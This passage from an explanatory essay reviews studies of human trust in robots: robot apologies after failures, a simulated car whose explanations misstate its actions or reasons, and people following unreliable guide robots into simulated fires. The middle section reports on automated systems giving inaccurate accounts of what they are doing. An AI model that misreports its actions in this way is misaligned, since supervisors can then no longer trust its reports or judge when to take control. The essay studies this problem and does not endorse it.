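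An apology may also restore some kinds of trust more than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. When it failed to deliver, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, regaining 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust regained 38% of the loss. After the failed delivery, ratings of the robot's warmth recovered fully, but those of its competence recovered only partly.

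That pattern is fairly sensible, since an apology is better evidence of friendly design than of skill. Every participant got the apology, though, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. A single trust score would have hidden the pattern. A supervisor deciding whether to leave the robot alone should care about competence, and an average that includes friendliness could make the robot look safer to leave alone than the supervisor believes it is.

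### Wrong words about good driving

A robot can also explain its actions badly even when it performs them well. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated automated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In the accurate version, the car might say it was braking for a pedestrian. In the second, it gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as braking for a cyclist. In the third, both were wrong, and the car might say it was merging right for a cyclist while it was slowing down.

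After each video, people gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control in that situation.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

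All differences between versions were highly significant. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving itself, even though the driving never changed.

Whether people were wrong to lose confidence depends on how faithful the explanations were. If the car announced a cyclist because its driving software had detected one, then it had misidentified a pedestrian and might brake too late next time, so losing confidence would be justified. If a separate program wrote the sentence and the driving software had correctly detected the pedestrian, the error reveals little about the driving. The participants couldn't tell these cases apart. Supervisors at a real company might be able to if engineers had tested whether the text affects the car's path, as researchers have done with some driving models.

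When the wrong announcement described an action that would have caused a crash, confidence fell by about another half point. This also makes sense if people believed the car was going to do what it announced.

The effect would probably be smaller for somebody supervising from a distance. These viewers could see the road, knew how to drive and watched each situation three times with a different explanation each time. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. If the hospital supervisor reads "bed across the main corridor" without a camera picture and never discovers that it is wrong, the error can't reduce their trust. The participants also never had to take control, so the last row of the table shows what people think they would do, which can be very different from what they do when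 a robot leads them somewhere.

### Following a robot that got lost

In 2016, researchers at Georgia Tech staged a mock fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already performed badly. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, first followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people followed it in the emergency even after it had proved unreliable and the researchers had told some of them it had broken down. Paul Robinette, one of the researchers, told R&D World (2016) that 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it, and three left by the marked emergency exit.

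The 42 people didn't all have the same experience with the robot, so the total can't show how well any one warning worked. According to CBS News, people began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency, but some still followed it. This suggests that recent, visible errors reduce trust more than earlier ones, but confirming this would require separate figures for each group.

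General warnings do not seem to be enough either. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people identify targets as enemies or civilians in a simulation, with random advice from a robot. The University of California, Merced's *Study* (2024) reports that about two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, although they had heard that its advice could be wrong. Some studies find the same overreliance on written advice, but the consequences in this scenario were much more serious.

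Another Merced experiment tested whether people would follow a robot that had admitted its own mistakes. The details come from a Korean news report by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*. About 300 students followed a guide robot through a virtual copy of a real laboratory. The robot took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistake. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. The researchers made the danger more convincing with the smell of smoke and warm air for the fire, and recorded screams and breaking glass for the shooting. The robot announced an emergency and told the students to follow it.

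Fifty-nine per cent of the students followed the robot past a safe exit or hiding place, towards the fire or the gunshots. The rate was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that didn't look human. Students who liked robots more were more likely to follow. When the robot lost power and stopped guiding them, they all fled or hid. They could evidently find safety without the robot, so not knowing the building can't fully explain why they followed it.

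The humanoid result seems to conflict with *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), in which Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues report that errors make people more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially an expressive one. Both could be true, because people can feel suspicious of a robot in conversation and still follow it in a fire. Similarly, they can report low confidence in a car without ever having to take over the driving.

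Most people still followed the robot after it admitted its wrong turns. The experiment can't show whether the admissions had any effect, because the report describes no group whose robot took the same wrong turns without admitting them. The share who followed was lower than the 37 out of 42 in 2016, but the robots, dangers and settings were all different.

Admitting a mistake could lower or raise people's trust in a robot. "I took a wrong turn" is evidence that the robot gets lost, which should make people doubt its route. It is also evidence that the robot notices when it is lost, and in the puzzle study people gave higher ratings to a robot that acknowledged its failures. Someone who has heard a robot admit two mistakes might later take its silence as a sign that the route is right. That is only a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing a robot that admits two mistakes with one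 that makes the same mistakes and says nothing.

They could also add a robot that states its limits while people are deciding where to go: "I don't know where the fire is. Use the exit on your left." Unlike an apology for an earlier wrong turn, this message tells people what the robot doesn't know and what to do about it. If many people still followed the robot past the exit, it would be safer for the robot to stop guiding them when it doesn't know where the danger is, since everyone in the virtual building found safety once the robot shut down.
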